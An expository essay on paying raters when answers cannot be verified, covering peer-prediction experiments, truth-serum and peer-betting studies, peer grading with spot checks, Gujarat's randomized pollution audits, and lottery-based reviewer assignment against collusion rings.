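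Some children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Both types give out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's make up 20% of the candies at type A and 70% at type B. Each child secretly receives one random candy. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays them based on how their claims compare. The house stands for the item, the candy for a rater's private impression of it, and the clown for whoever collects the ratings.

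In the first version, the clown compared each player's claim with that of one randomly chosen peer:

| | Peer says M&M | Peer says gummy bear |
|---|---|---|
| Player says M&M | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player says gummy bear | $0.30 | $1.20 |

The chance of getting an M&M is (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45, and the chance that two players both get one is (0.2² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.265. A player with an M&M should therefore put the chance that a peer has one at 0.265/0.45, or 58.9%. By the same reasoning, a player with a gummy bear should put the chance that a peer also has a gummy bear at 66.4%.

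Suppose the other players are honest. A player with an M&M then expects 0.589 × $1.50 + 0.411 × $0.10 = $0.92 for reporting it honestly and $0.67 for lying. A player with a gummy bear expects $0.90 for honesty and $0.57 for lying. So honesty is an equilibrium, and it pays an average of $0.91 a round.

But if all the players say "M&M" whichever candy they hold, each gets $1.50, the highest possible rate, and the clown learns nothing about the house. This is also an equilibrium, because anyone who said "gummy bear" instead would get $0.30.

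Gao and colleagues recruited players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. 1,988 people played 861 games. Each received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round. In the versions with peer payments, groups of three or four strangers stayed together throughout. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of one another's earlier claims. The researchers told players that they could claim either candy and that the clown had no way of checking.

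A player who holds an M&M and says "M&M" might be honest, or might say "M&M" whatever the candy, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that inferred each player's strategy from the whole series of candies and claims. A simpler method gave almost the same results.

### Five ways to pay

The researchers tried four peer payment rules and a flat rate, using the results of earlier treatments to design later ones.

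| Treatment | Average pay per round if all are honest | Pay per round if all say the same | Games ending on an empty pattern | Games ending in honesty | Honest players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three players, M&M pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on "M&M" | About 5% | About 15% throughout |
| 2. Three players, both candies pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "gummy bear" | Under 4% | 32% at the start |
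| 3. Four players, unanimity unstable | $0.91 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None | 20% throughout |
| 4. Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on "M&M" | None | 16% throughout |
| 5. One player, flat pay | $0.90 | – | – | – | About two thirds throughout |

In treatment 1, a third of the players said "M&M" throughout, and another third switched to it during the game. The paper gives the share of honest games as 5% in one place and below 4% in another. Treatment 2 made the two empty patterns equally profitable, in the hope that players wouldn't know which to choose. They usually chose gummy bears, which make up 55% of the candies, and some said afterwards that this was deliberate.

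In treatments 3 and 4, each player's pay depended on what all three peers said. In treatment 3, players earned $0.80 each if all four agreed, but a lone dissenter earned $0.90, so unanimity wasn't stable. A three-to-one split was stable, but the players were strangers who couldn't talk, and they rarely reached it. More than half used a strategy close to tossing a coin instead of reporting honestly, perhaps because they couldn't work out the payment rule. About 11% of games seem to have settled into an equilibrium of random claims, which is also uninformative.

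Treatment 4 gave players little reason to be honest. If the other three players were honest, a player with a gummy bear could expect $0.39 for admitting it and $0.37 for saying "M&M". Over a whole game, always saying "M&M" would have reduced the expected bonus by about a cent. By the end, 26% of players were doing it. Treatment 3 is a better test because a lie there cost about 17 cents a round on average.

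Counting games also makes honesty look rarer than it was, because one dishonest player stops a whole game from counting as honest. If 20% of players are honest and the researchers group them at random, all four players will be honest in about one game in 600. Comparing individual players is fairer, and flat pay still did far better that way. If the researchers had grouped the flat-pay players in threes, about 30% of the groups would have been completely honest.

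The players on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so they had no one to imitate. That may explain some of the gap.

### When honesty takes effort

Gao and colleagues point out that honesty also took little effort in this game, since players only had to report a candy they could already see. A careful rater may have to read two long answers and check the facts. Under flat pay, a rater who clicks at random earns as much as one who reads, so it would be optimistic to expect two thirds of raters to be diligent because two thirds of these players were honest. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit work in which honesty takes much more effort than gaming the payments.

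That doesn't necessarily follow, because the empty pattern also saves effort. If looking at the candy had cost 20 cents, honesty in treatment 1 would have been worth $0.71 a round, and saying "M&M" without looking would still have been worth $1.50. Peer payments help when raters would otherwise click carelessly and don't find a profitable pattern.

Raters may find one quickly. Gao and colleagues note that their players faced the same peers for many rounds, and they wanted to try reshuffling the groups after each round, which would make it harder to learn what particular partners do. Reshuffling would do less about the third of players in treatment 1 who said "M&M" from the beginning, since they could get that idea from the payment table alone. Making raters fund one another's payments would at least have made it impossible for all of them to profit at once, but none of the treatments did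 that.

### Truth serums and the power of an announcement

Experiments with the Bayesian truth serum have gone better. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, without telling them that a third were made up. The top-scoring third of the truth-serum group won $25 each, as did a random third of the control group. The truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer made-up items but about as many real ones. This held even when the researchers also paid people 10 cents for every item they said they recognised. The truth-serum group also spent longer on the questionnaire, 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds.

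In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research. Those given incentives to tell the truth admitted to more questionable practices, and the effect was larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend.

It's less clear that the scoring formula was responsible. Weaver and Prelec told participants that honest people would score higher on average, and that an MIT professor had invented the method and published it in *Science*. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It could work just as well without a formula, as long as people believed the announcement.

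In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017), thousands of people tossed a coin in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. Tails made up 43% of reports in the control group and 47% in the truth serum group, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had been honest. But the theory assumes that a person's own answer is evidence about other people's answers, which isn't true of a fair coin toss. The difference more likely came from telling people that an algorithm could detect lies. In a similar test with dice, showing people their scores as they chose did not significantly increase honesty beyond the effect of that announcement.

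Weaver and Prelec ran one experiment without the announcement. Participants saw only their scores, and they claimed fewer made-up items as the survey went on. This is better evidence for the formula itself, though Lehmann still considers it weak.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind and found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak. He doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. He thinks a major reason is that most of the formulas are too hard to explain to the people they are supposed to motivate. Some results were also null. In a 2022 study he describes, the truth serum didn't change how people answered questions about their health, well-being and language skills, though it slightly reduced their tendency to accept a pre-selected answer.

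### Simpler bets and richer impressions

Tests outside the laboratory are rare. In *Paying for the Truth*, Roth and Rigol (2016) report a field experiment with a version of the truth serum that works for small groups. They found that respondents would maximise their expected payoff, given their own beliefs, by answering truthfully. This conclusion depends partly on the statistical model Roth and Rigol fitted to the answers.

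Lehmann also describes a 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some earned more for coming close to the predictions of a separate group of highly skilled forecasters. These participants were more accurate than people on flat pay. They were about as accurate as people whose pay depended on what actually happened, and put in as much time. But because the skilled forecasters were proven experts, the trial was closer to marking people against a trusted source than to having peers judge one another.

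*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) addressed both complexity and effort. Before anyone answers, the organiser announces the share of "yes" answers that people expect. Answering "yes" is a bet that the actual share will be higher, and answering "no" is a bet that it will be lower. If the expected share is 40% and the actual share is 50%, those who said "yes" gain in proportion to the 10-point difference and those who said "no" lose the same amount. People can understand the bet without trusting a hidden formula.

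In the first of their two experiments, participants could either do a tedious task to get the information they needed or answer at random. Paying for correct answers raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points over flat pay. Peer betting raised it by about 15 points, nearly two thirds as much, without using the correct answers. *Trick or Treat* couldn't provide this kind of evidence because its players had no work to avoid. In the second experiment, a health survey during the pandemic, more people admitted to breaking guidelines under peer betting than under flat pay. Nobody could check those admissions, but people had more reason to hide a breach than to invent one.

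Peer betting cancels all bets if everyone gives the same answer, so a unanimous group earns nothing. A group that could talk and share its winnings might get round this by having one member say "no" and the rest say "yes". If the announced figure were 50%, nearly all of them would win and could compensate the loser. An organiser could look for such groups with spot checks, or use payment rules that compare reports across several tasks.

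Most of this theory also assumes that raters can report everything they notice. Someone choosing between two chatbot answers may find one far better or barely better, but often has only two buttons. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, modelled raters who turn an impression on a continuous scale into one of two reports by choosing a cut-off, such as how much better an answer must be before they call it better. For several well-known payment rules, most of the equilibria in the simpler theory disappeared. The payment rule also affects which cut-offs are stable. Frongillo and colleagues designed a new rule with more stable cut-offs, which gives the organiser more control over which cut-off raters use.

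## Peer grading with a few trusted checks

Peer prediction is meant for cases where nobody can supply a correct answer. In a university course, by contrast, an instructor or teaching assistant can give any piece of homework a grade that students will accept, but a large class produces far more homework than the staff can read. Many courses therefore have students grade one another's work, and the staff check a few of the grades.

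### Full marks for everyone

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class of 83 students who used a tool called CrowdGrader for 27 assignments, each grading five pieces of homework per assignment. Students earned credit for agreeing with the consensus grade. The first assignments were easy, and much of the work deserved full marks. Then more and more students gave full marks to everything, and by the 13th assignment 60% of them did. Careful students lost credit for noticing obvious flaws. The share of students giving full marks to everything fell sharply when the instructor announced a penalty, but it rose again because the hastily introduced procedure didn't work.

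The Halloween players who all said "M&M" had reached the same kind of uninformative equilibrium. The students had another reason to favor theirs, because it also gave them full marks on their own homework.

An earlier version of the tool made students rank the homework, which prevents this trick because nobody can put everything first. Students intensely disliked ranking, partly because they couldn't call two pieces equally good, and the developers switched to grades.

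### Agreement beyond chance

Students who give everything full marks agree with their peers just as often about different homework as about the same homework. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) used this to design a better scoring rule in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. Suppose Ann and Ben have both graded an essay. Each earns 1 point if their grades match. The instructor then takes a second essay that Ann graded and a third that Ben graded, and subtracts 1 point from each student if those two grades match. Neither student knows beforehand which essays the instructor will use for each comparison.

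Suppose there are two equally common grades, "good" and "poor". If everyone always says "good", each student earns 1 − 1 = 0. Students who toss a coin earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. Honest students who agree 80% of the time earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average, and the instructor can scale up the payments to make reading worth the effort.

More generally, if a share h of the essays is good and each careful student is right with probability q, honesty earns

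2(2q − 1)² × h(1 − h).

(The paper leaves out the 2, which doesn't affect its argument.) Students who agree 80% of the time are each right about 89% of the time. If 95% of the essays were good, the same students would earn only 0.06 instead of 0.3. The incentive to read is therefore weakest when nearly all the work is good. The CrowdGrader class was in roughly this situation when it started to go wrong.

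Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. That is a big improvement on the first Halloween payment rule, which paid the most for an empty answer.

Their proof covers only two grades. On a scale from 1 to 5, a student who thinks an essay deserves a 1 should expect some peers to give it a 2. Students could then increase their rewards by all reporting 1 whenever they thought the grade was 1 or 2. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues looked for this problem in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades met the condition that rules it out, and none of those with four or five did.

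They proposed counting two different grades as a match if they occur together on the same essay more often than chance would predict. A 1 and a 2 would then match, so students gain nothing by reporting both as the same grade. Under this rule, no strategy earns more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the essays earns zero. However, raters may have no incentive to make fine distinctions. For example, if people who see an ape often say "monkey", the rule may reward both words equally.

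### Agreeing about length

These guarantees assume that a student who makes no effort learns nothing about the essay. But anyone can see at a glance how long it is. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed how much damage such a cue can do. (Gao also led the Halloween experiment.)

Suppose half the essays are long, and every student calls the long ones "good" and the short ones "poor". Any two students then always agree about the same essay, but their grades for different essays match only half the time. Each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without reading the essays, compared with 0.3 for grading honestly. With five equally common grades and a cue that sorts essays evenly among them, following the cue would earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Subtracting chance agreement catches students who always give the same grade, but not students who all base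 their grades on the same cue instead of on quality.

No cleverer formula fully solves this. Gao and colleagues proved an impossibility result under three conditions:

- The instructor computes rewards from the students' reports alone.
- The payment rule has to work without knowledge of the signal distribution, meaning how often students form each impression and how often their impressions agree. It also has to work for any group of three or more.
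- Students can observe at least two things about each essay, and the rule could support honest reporting of either one.

For every such rule, there are situations in which reporting quality honestly isn't the equilibrium that gives every student the highest reward. If judging quality takes effort and observing the other cue takes none, there are situations in which every student is better off reporting the cue.

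To prove this, suppose neatness and quality happen to produce the same pattern of impressions, with half the essays seeming good and two students agreeing 80% of the time. Reports about neatness then look exactly like reports about quality, so the rule has to reward both equally. Neatness takes a glance to judge and quality takes ten minutes, so every student prefers to report neatness. The same argument works for any cue whose pattern earns at least as high a reward as the pattern for quality.

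This worst-case result doesn't imply that students in every class will find a cue that benefits them. An instructor who knows the usual pattern of quality grades could spot some cues, since perfect agreement would look suspicious, but couldn't detect a cue that produces the same pattern as quality.

Shnayder and colleagues replied that honest reporting still earns the most if students' impressions of quality agree and vary enough. For example, if two students shared a vague impression of fluency 70% of the time, reporting it would earn them 0.2, while honest reporting would earn 0.3. The instructor could raise all the payments until the difference covered the effort of reading. But if reporting fluency earned 0.5, more than honest reporting, raising the payments would make things worse.

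De Alfaro and colleagues thought students would never agree to grade by some arbitrary feature, because those whose homework lacked it would object. They had never seen it happen in CrowdGrader. That argument is reasonable for classmates, who have to live with the grades they give one another, but much weaker for raters who judge strangers' work and lose nothing if the grades are arbitrary. Length is also not a very arbitrary feature, and students could each settle on it without coordinating.

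### Checking some and paying a flat sum for the rest

Gao and colleagues recommend dropping the peer comparison. With probability p, a trusted evaluator grades the essay, and the student earns a reward R for agreeing. Otherwise the student receives a flat sum W whatever they reported. If careful reading has a cost c, a careful student expects

p × R × (chance of agreeing after reading) + (1 − p) × W − c,

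and a student who takes a shortcut expects

p × R × (chance of agreeing without reading) + (1 − p) × W.

The flat sums cancel. If g is the amount by which reading raises the chance of agreeing with the evaluator, reading is worthwhile when pRg is at least c, or

p ≥ c / (gR).

Suppose reading an essay costs a student the equivalent of $1 in effort. Students who read agree with the teaching assistant 80% of the time, and those who grade by length agree 50% of the time, a difference g of 0.3. With a reward of $20, the assistant has to check at least 1/(0.3 × 20) of the essays, or one in six. Each check covers everyone who graded that essay.

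Better shortcuts require more checks. If long essays were somewhat better, and grading by length matched the assistant 65% of the time, g would fall to 0.15 and the assistant would have to check one in three. If a shortcut matched the assistant as often as reading did, no number of checks would give graders a reason to read, but there would also be little need for them to.

These formulas don't include other students' reports, so reading is the best choice even if the rest of the class is copying length. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Under peer prediction, by contrast, honesty is the best choice only if enough other people are honest.

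Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checking as wasteful, saying nobody could check enough items to motivate effort. Under the formula, whether that is true depends on the reward, since doubling R halves the number of checks needed. But a larger reward also makes pay depend more on luck. In the example, a careful student still disagrees with the assistant one time in five and loses $20 whenever that happens on a checked essay.

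"Honesty" also has a narrower meaning here, because a student does best by predicting what the assistant will say. If the assistant overrates long essays, students gain by overrating them too. In Coyne's terms, spot checks make raters an extension of whoever does the checking.

### How peer payments can increase the need for checks

Gao and colleagues found that checking some essays and using peer prediction for the rest can require more checks than checking alone, because a student who stops copying the group loses peer-prediction payments.

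In the example, suppose the course replaces the flat sum with $20 times agreement beyond chance. Students who all copy length now earn $10 per essay, while students in an honest class earn $6 on an unchecked essay and $16 on a checked one. After subtracting $1 for effort, an honest class does as well as a copying class only if the assistant checks half the essays. One student who starts reading while everyone else copies would earn nothing on average from unchecked essays, so the assistant would have to check 69% to make reading worthwhile, whereas 17% was enough with the flat sum.

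Gao and colleagues proved that this holds more generally if copying the cue is an equilibrium and pays at least as well as honesty when there are no checks and reading takes no effort. Flat pay then needs no more checks to make honesty dominant than the combined method needs to make honesty the best-paying equilibrium. They showed that payment rules from twelve earlier papers meet the condition when students share a cue that takes no effort to observe and sorts items evenly among the possible grades.

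The comparison does set peer prediction a demanding test. If students never coordinate on a cue, the payments of Dasgupta and Ghosh can support honesty without any checks at all. And Gao and colleagues treated rewards as free, which is realistic for course credit but not for wages. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, found that earlier ways of comparing the two methods had given contradictory results. They proposed a common measure that expresses how effective a peer-prediction rule is in terms of spot checks. (Their co-author Paul Resnick also helped invent peer prediction.)

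The first scheme that de Alfaro and colleagues designed happens to illustrate the cost of peer comparison. If the instructor has graded something that a student also graded, the instructor's grade determines the student's score. Otherwise the student's peers do. Lazy grading stops being an equilibrium once the chance of a comparison with the instructor exceeds

√(C / (ασ²)),

where C is the cost of a careful review, α is the weight of the penalty for inaccurate grading, and σ is the error that the instructor will tolerate. In their example of a typical class, with five-minute reviews, this comes to √0.25, or 50%. If 100 students grade five pieces each, the instructor has to grade 13 to reach that figure. With a flat sum for the other students, the square root would disappear. The chance would only have to be 25%, and six pieces would be enough.

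Even so, the scheme seems to have helped. Before CrowdGrader introduced it, 24.3% of students gave full marks to everything they graded. On 31 later assignments where instructors and assistants graded some of the work, 11.3% did. When instructors graded work that students had given top grades, their grades were within 10% of the students' only 73% of the time, so De Alfaro and colleagues went too far in concluding that unjustified full marks had effectively ceased. The drop also comes from a before-and-after comparison, and instructors chose whether to use the option, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

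### A tree of raters

Thirteen pieces of homework are manageable for a class of 100, but a class of 10,000 would need about 1,300. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore designed a second scheme in which students check one another under the instructor's supervision.

The software arranges everyone at random in a tree, with the instructor at the top. Each person shares one piece of homework with each person directly below them. Both grade it, and the lower person's score depends on how closely the two grades match. Students don't know which of their pieces the person above has also graded. If everyone supervises five others, the instructor grades only five pieces, and the layers below hold 5, 25, 125 and 625 students, or 780 in total. Everyone does the same job, so nobody has to judge other people's reviews as Slashdot's meta-moderators did.

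The argument for honesty starts with the instructor, who grades accurately, so students in the first layer do best by grading accurately too. Students in the second layer then face accurate supervisors and have the same incentive, and so on. Grading by length fails because the instructor's checks would penalize it in the first layer. If each person supervises K others, a lazy review has a 1-in-K chance of being the one that the supervisor has also graded, so the penalty has to be more than K times the effort saved. For example, if skipping a review saves effort worth half a mark and K is 5, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 marks.

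In practice, one careless student near the top of the tree could weaken the incentives of everyone below, and the careful students among them would lose marks unfairly. Gao and colleagues add that the honest equilibrium exists only if students know which layer they are in, so the scheme can't treat everyone alike. CrowdGrader's classroom results come from the first scheme and aren't evidence about the tree.

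### Three years of weekly essays

Two of the three critics of peer prediction had already tried a flat reward with spot checks on their own students. *Mechanical TA* (2015), by Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, describes three years of a course on computers and society at the University of British Columbia. About 70 students a year wrote 11 weekly essays of around 300 words, more than the teaching assistants could have graded alone. In the final version, three students graded each essay without knowing who wrote it, and the median became its grade.

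All students began in a supervised group. An assistant graded every essay these students reviewed, marked their reviews, and ignored the grades they gave. Students who reviewed well enough became independent, and their grades counted. They got full marks for each review unless an assistant checked it, which is the flat sum in practice. Assistants checked some essays at random and every essay with a high grade, so that students couldn't save effort by grading generously. An assistant who found a poor review could go back and mark the same student's earlier ones. Authors could appeal against a grade, but had to explain why in at least 100 words.

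In 2011 the standard for independence was low, and the assistants later had to return many students to supervision. By 2013 the standard was higher, and students could practise on old essays that the assistants had already graded. Nearly a third of the students became independent after one assignment, all were by the end of the course, and only one had to return to supervision. Even with the practice essays, nobody qualified before the first assignment, so the assistants had to grade all of it.

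Preparing the practice essays also showed that trusted evaluators need some preparation before others can rely on their grades. Four assistants graded 27 essays, met to reconcile their grades, and discarded the essays they couldn't agree on. In the process, they found ambiguities in the grading instructions, which they rewrote several times.

Independent students wrote clearly better reviews than supervised ones. That is good evidence that the course promoted the right people, but it doesn't show that spot checks kept them careful, since no comparable class went without checks. Exam results also improved in 2013. The course introduced the practice essays and the more detailed instructions that same year, so either could have caused the improvement, or the students may have been better.

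Appeals discourage grades that are too low, and checking every high grade discourages generosity, but a lazy student can still give everything a grade near the class average. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes a successor system that looks for this. Its software estimates how likely each student is to have made an effort and how accurate they are when they do. Students who always choose the average get a low score, and the software can return them to supervision or direct an assistant to check their work. It can also mix practice essays in with real ones, much as commercial labelling firms use questions with known answers.

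Because assistants no longer have to choose essays at random, they can check the ones where a problem seems likely. But the estimates depend partly on how well students agree with one another, so a group that graded by length could look reliable until an assistant's check or a practice essay showed otherwise. Some random checks would therefore still be useful.

### When only the top score counts

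The calculations so far assume that raters care about their average score. But students may care only about getting an A, and paid raters may receive a bonus only above some threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) found that in such cases existing peer-prediction rules can reward dishonesty, even if honesty gives the highest average score.

One well-known rule gives more points for agreeing on a rare answer. Suppose 20% of essays are poor, so a match on "poor" earns 5 points and a match on "good" earns 1.25. If two honest students both say "poor" 15% of the time and both say "good" 75% of the time, each averages 1.69 points. A student who always says "poor" while the other is honest averages only 1 point, but has a 20% chance of earning 5 points, compared with 15% for an honest student. Lying therefore gives a better chance of a bonus if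 only a top score earns one.

A simple solution is to turn each score into a lottery ticket, where a higher score gives a better chance of a fixed prize. Honesty then maximises the chance of winning, so it suits anyone who prefers winning to losing. But two equally careful raters can end up with very different pay. Averaging several smaller lotteries reduces this problem.

For questions with two answers, Zhang and colleagues also designed a rule called enforced agreement. The organiser decides in advance how many times each answer should appear, say 50 "good" and 50 "poor". If a rater reports 70 "good", the software changes 20 at random to "poor" before comparing the answers with a peer's. Raters therefore gain nothing by overusing the more common answer. But raters who all call the longer half of the essays "good" would have the right number of each answer and agree every time, so enforced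 agreement would still need trusted checks to catch them.

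## Pollution auditors and paper reviewers assigned by lot

An auditor has a strong reason to be lenient if the company under audit decides whom to hire next year. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories with a high potential to pollute have had to file a yearly environmental audit since 1996, and each factory chose and paid the private firm that measured its pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test, run with the state regulator, in which a lottery picked the auditor and the factory no longer paid.

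### Gujarat's audits before the trial

The High Court of Gujarat set up the audits and anticipated some of the conflicts of interest. The rules already provided for rationing and rotation, at least on paper. A team of auditors could take on at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

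These rules didn't stop auditors from serving the factories. A factory that had to replace its auditor after three years could pick another lenient one, so a reputation for leniency brought auditors more business. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

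To check the auditors' readings, Duflo and colleagues sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors had put 73% of factories just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it) and 7% above it. The engineers found 19% just below the limit and 59% above it. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

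### A lottery, a new paymaster and surprise checks

The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- A lottery chose the auditor, and the factory had to accept the result.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
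- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks are a kind of spot check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some dishonesty probably remained, since auditors still put 39% of the factories just below the limit for dust and soot, while the engineers put 14% there.

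Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the new rules applied, which is strong evidence of capture. A smaller comparison that also accounted for how much each factory actually polluted found a difference in the same direction, but the result was less certain (p = 0.12).

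About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones released less into the water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom took harsh action over small violations, but it usually threatened to close factories that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to lose from an honest audit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules also inflate the estimate, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

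### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They also expected the rules to depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could have pocketed the higher fee and still invented their readings. Without the lottery, factories could have kept choosing lenient auditors. At the old fee, even an honest auditor could not have afforded to take all the measurements.

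The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other new rules, which provides some evidence about its effect. When it began, the pollution auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The bonus started at the same time for every factory under the new rules, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise. Auditors had also reported more pollution under the new rules before the bonus began, so it can't explain the whole improvement.

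The amounts suggest that the bonus wasn't enough by itself. The researchers estimate that taking the measurements added about 26,000 rupees per factory to an auditor's costs. Falling from the best-paid group to the worst-paid cost only 17,500. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would have made more money by inventing the readings, so fear of losing a licence or future work probably mattered too.

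The researchers tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (All four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research centre.) The trial lasted only two years, though, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who do the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

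### Rotation without a new paymaster

Financial auditing in the United States uses a milder remedy. A company chooses and pays its audit firm, but the partner who leads the audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. The rule is meant to bring in someone who will question things the previous partner had come to accept.

In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used data from the US audit regulator to study these handovers between 2008 and 2014. According to a 2020 report in CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication, their sample included 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner made them better.

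Audit hours rose after a change of partner and later fell, presumably because the new partner had to get to know the client. Fees fell and then rose, so the audit firms seem to have absorbed much of the cost of the extra hours. The firms also used "shadowing", in which the next partner follows the current one before taking over. This preserves knowledge but may also pass on the old partner's assumptions, which could be one reason why changing partners made so little difference.

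An earlier version of the study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), also looked at companies that switched audit firms and at partners who left early. Both were more disruptive than a scheduled handover and more likely to affect audit quality. But unscheduled changes often have a cause, such as a dispute, so they are poor evidence about what would happen if every company had to change its audit firm. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator recommended compulsory auditor rotation when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but the reform left it out.

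These studies don't show that lotteries work and rotation doesn't. The American auditors worked for large public companies under closer supervision, and if few of their partners were captured, rotation had little to correct. Rotation also left each new rater with the same reason to please the client, since a new partner still works for a firm that the client can dismiss, and in Gujarat the factory chose its next auditor. Random assignment can waste knowledge if it happens too often. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year where learning a client's books takes a long time.

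### Collusion rings at computer science conferences

Reviewers of scientific papers can reward one another with praise instead of money. The computer scientist Michael Littman described this practice in 2021 in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Large conferences ask reviewers to bid on papers by saying which ones they would like to review. In a collusion ring, authors tell one another the titles of their supposedly anonymous papers, hide their connections, and bid on one another's work, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Then they write glowing reviews. Some also lobby senior reviewers in private or send threatening emails to honest ones. Three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of such practices, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'plot promotions using conference collusion rings'*.

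Bidding helps organisers match thousands of specialised papers with people who can understand them. It also gives reviewers some choice over what they rate, as Slashdot's moderators had when rating comments. A reviewer can use that choice to help a friend, or to get a rival's paper and reject it.

One friendly reviewer can make a big difference to a paper's chances, because the conferences Littman describes accept only 15% to 25% of papers and their verdicts vary a lot. In 2014, two separate committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed some of the same papers. One committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted.

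### A lottery with a cap

Conference software traditionally gives each possible pairing of a reviewer and a paper a match score, based on the reviewer's bid and how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's own work. It then picks the assignment with the highest total score. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated an attack on this method using data from ICLR 2018, another AI conference. A dishonest reviewer bid for one target paper and against all the others. The reviewer with the eighth-best match for the paper never got it without bidding, but always got it with the dishonest bids. Even the reviewer with the hundredth-best match got it more than a quarter of the time with such bids.

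Their solution is to cap each reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper. If S(r,p) is the match score of reviewer r for paper p, and x(r,p) is the probability that r gets p, the software maximises

the sum of S(r,p) × x(r,p) over all reviewers and papers,

under three constraints:

- Each x(r,p) lies between 0 and the cap.
- The probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviews it needs.
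- The probabilities for each reviewer add up to no more than the number of papers that reviewer can take.

This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers can solve efficiently even when very large. A lottery then turns the probabilities into an actual assignment.

Suppose a paper needs one reviewer, and Ann's match score is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.8. Assigning the paper to the best match always gives it to Ann. If each reviewer's chance of getting it is capped at 50%, Ann and Ben each get it half the time, and the expected score is 0.85, or 94% of the maximum. If Ann bids dishonestly and raises her score to 1, her chance is still 50%.

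The lottery must also keep each reviewer within their workload limit. Suppose Ann and Ben can take one paper each, and each should have a 50% chance of getting either of two papers. One coin toss can assign both papers. On heads Ann gets the first paper and Ben the second, and on tails they swap. For a whole conference, the software applies the same method to longer loops of reviewers and papers.

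On the ICLR data, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a cap of 50% kept 90.8% of the maximum total score. Jecmen and colleagues then divided the reviewers into random groups of 15, to represent institutions, and banned members of the same group from reviewing the same paper. The ban did not reduce the score further.

The score only predicts how well reviewers suit the papers, so a 9% lower score doesn't mean the reviews would be 9% worse. The amount of cheating the lottery prevents is also hard to measure exactly because, as Jecmen and colleagues point out, nobody knows which reviewers at a real conference are cheating.

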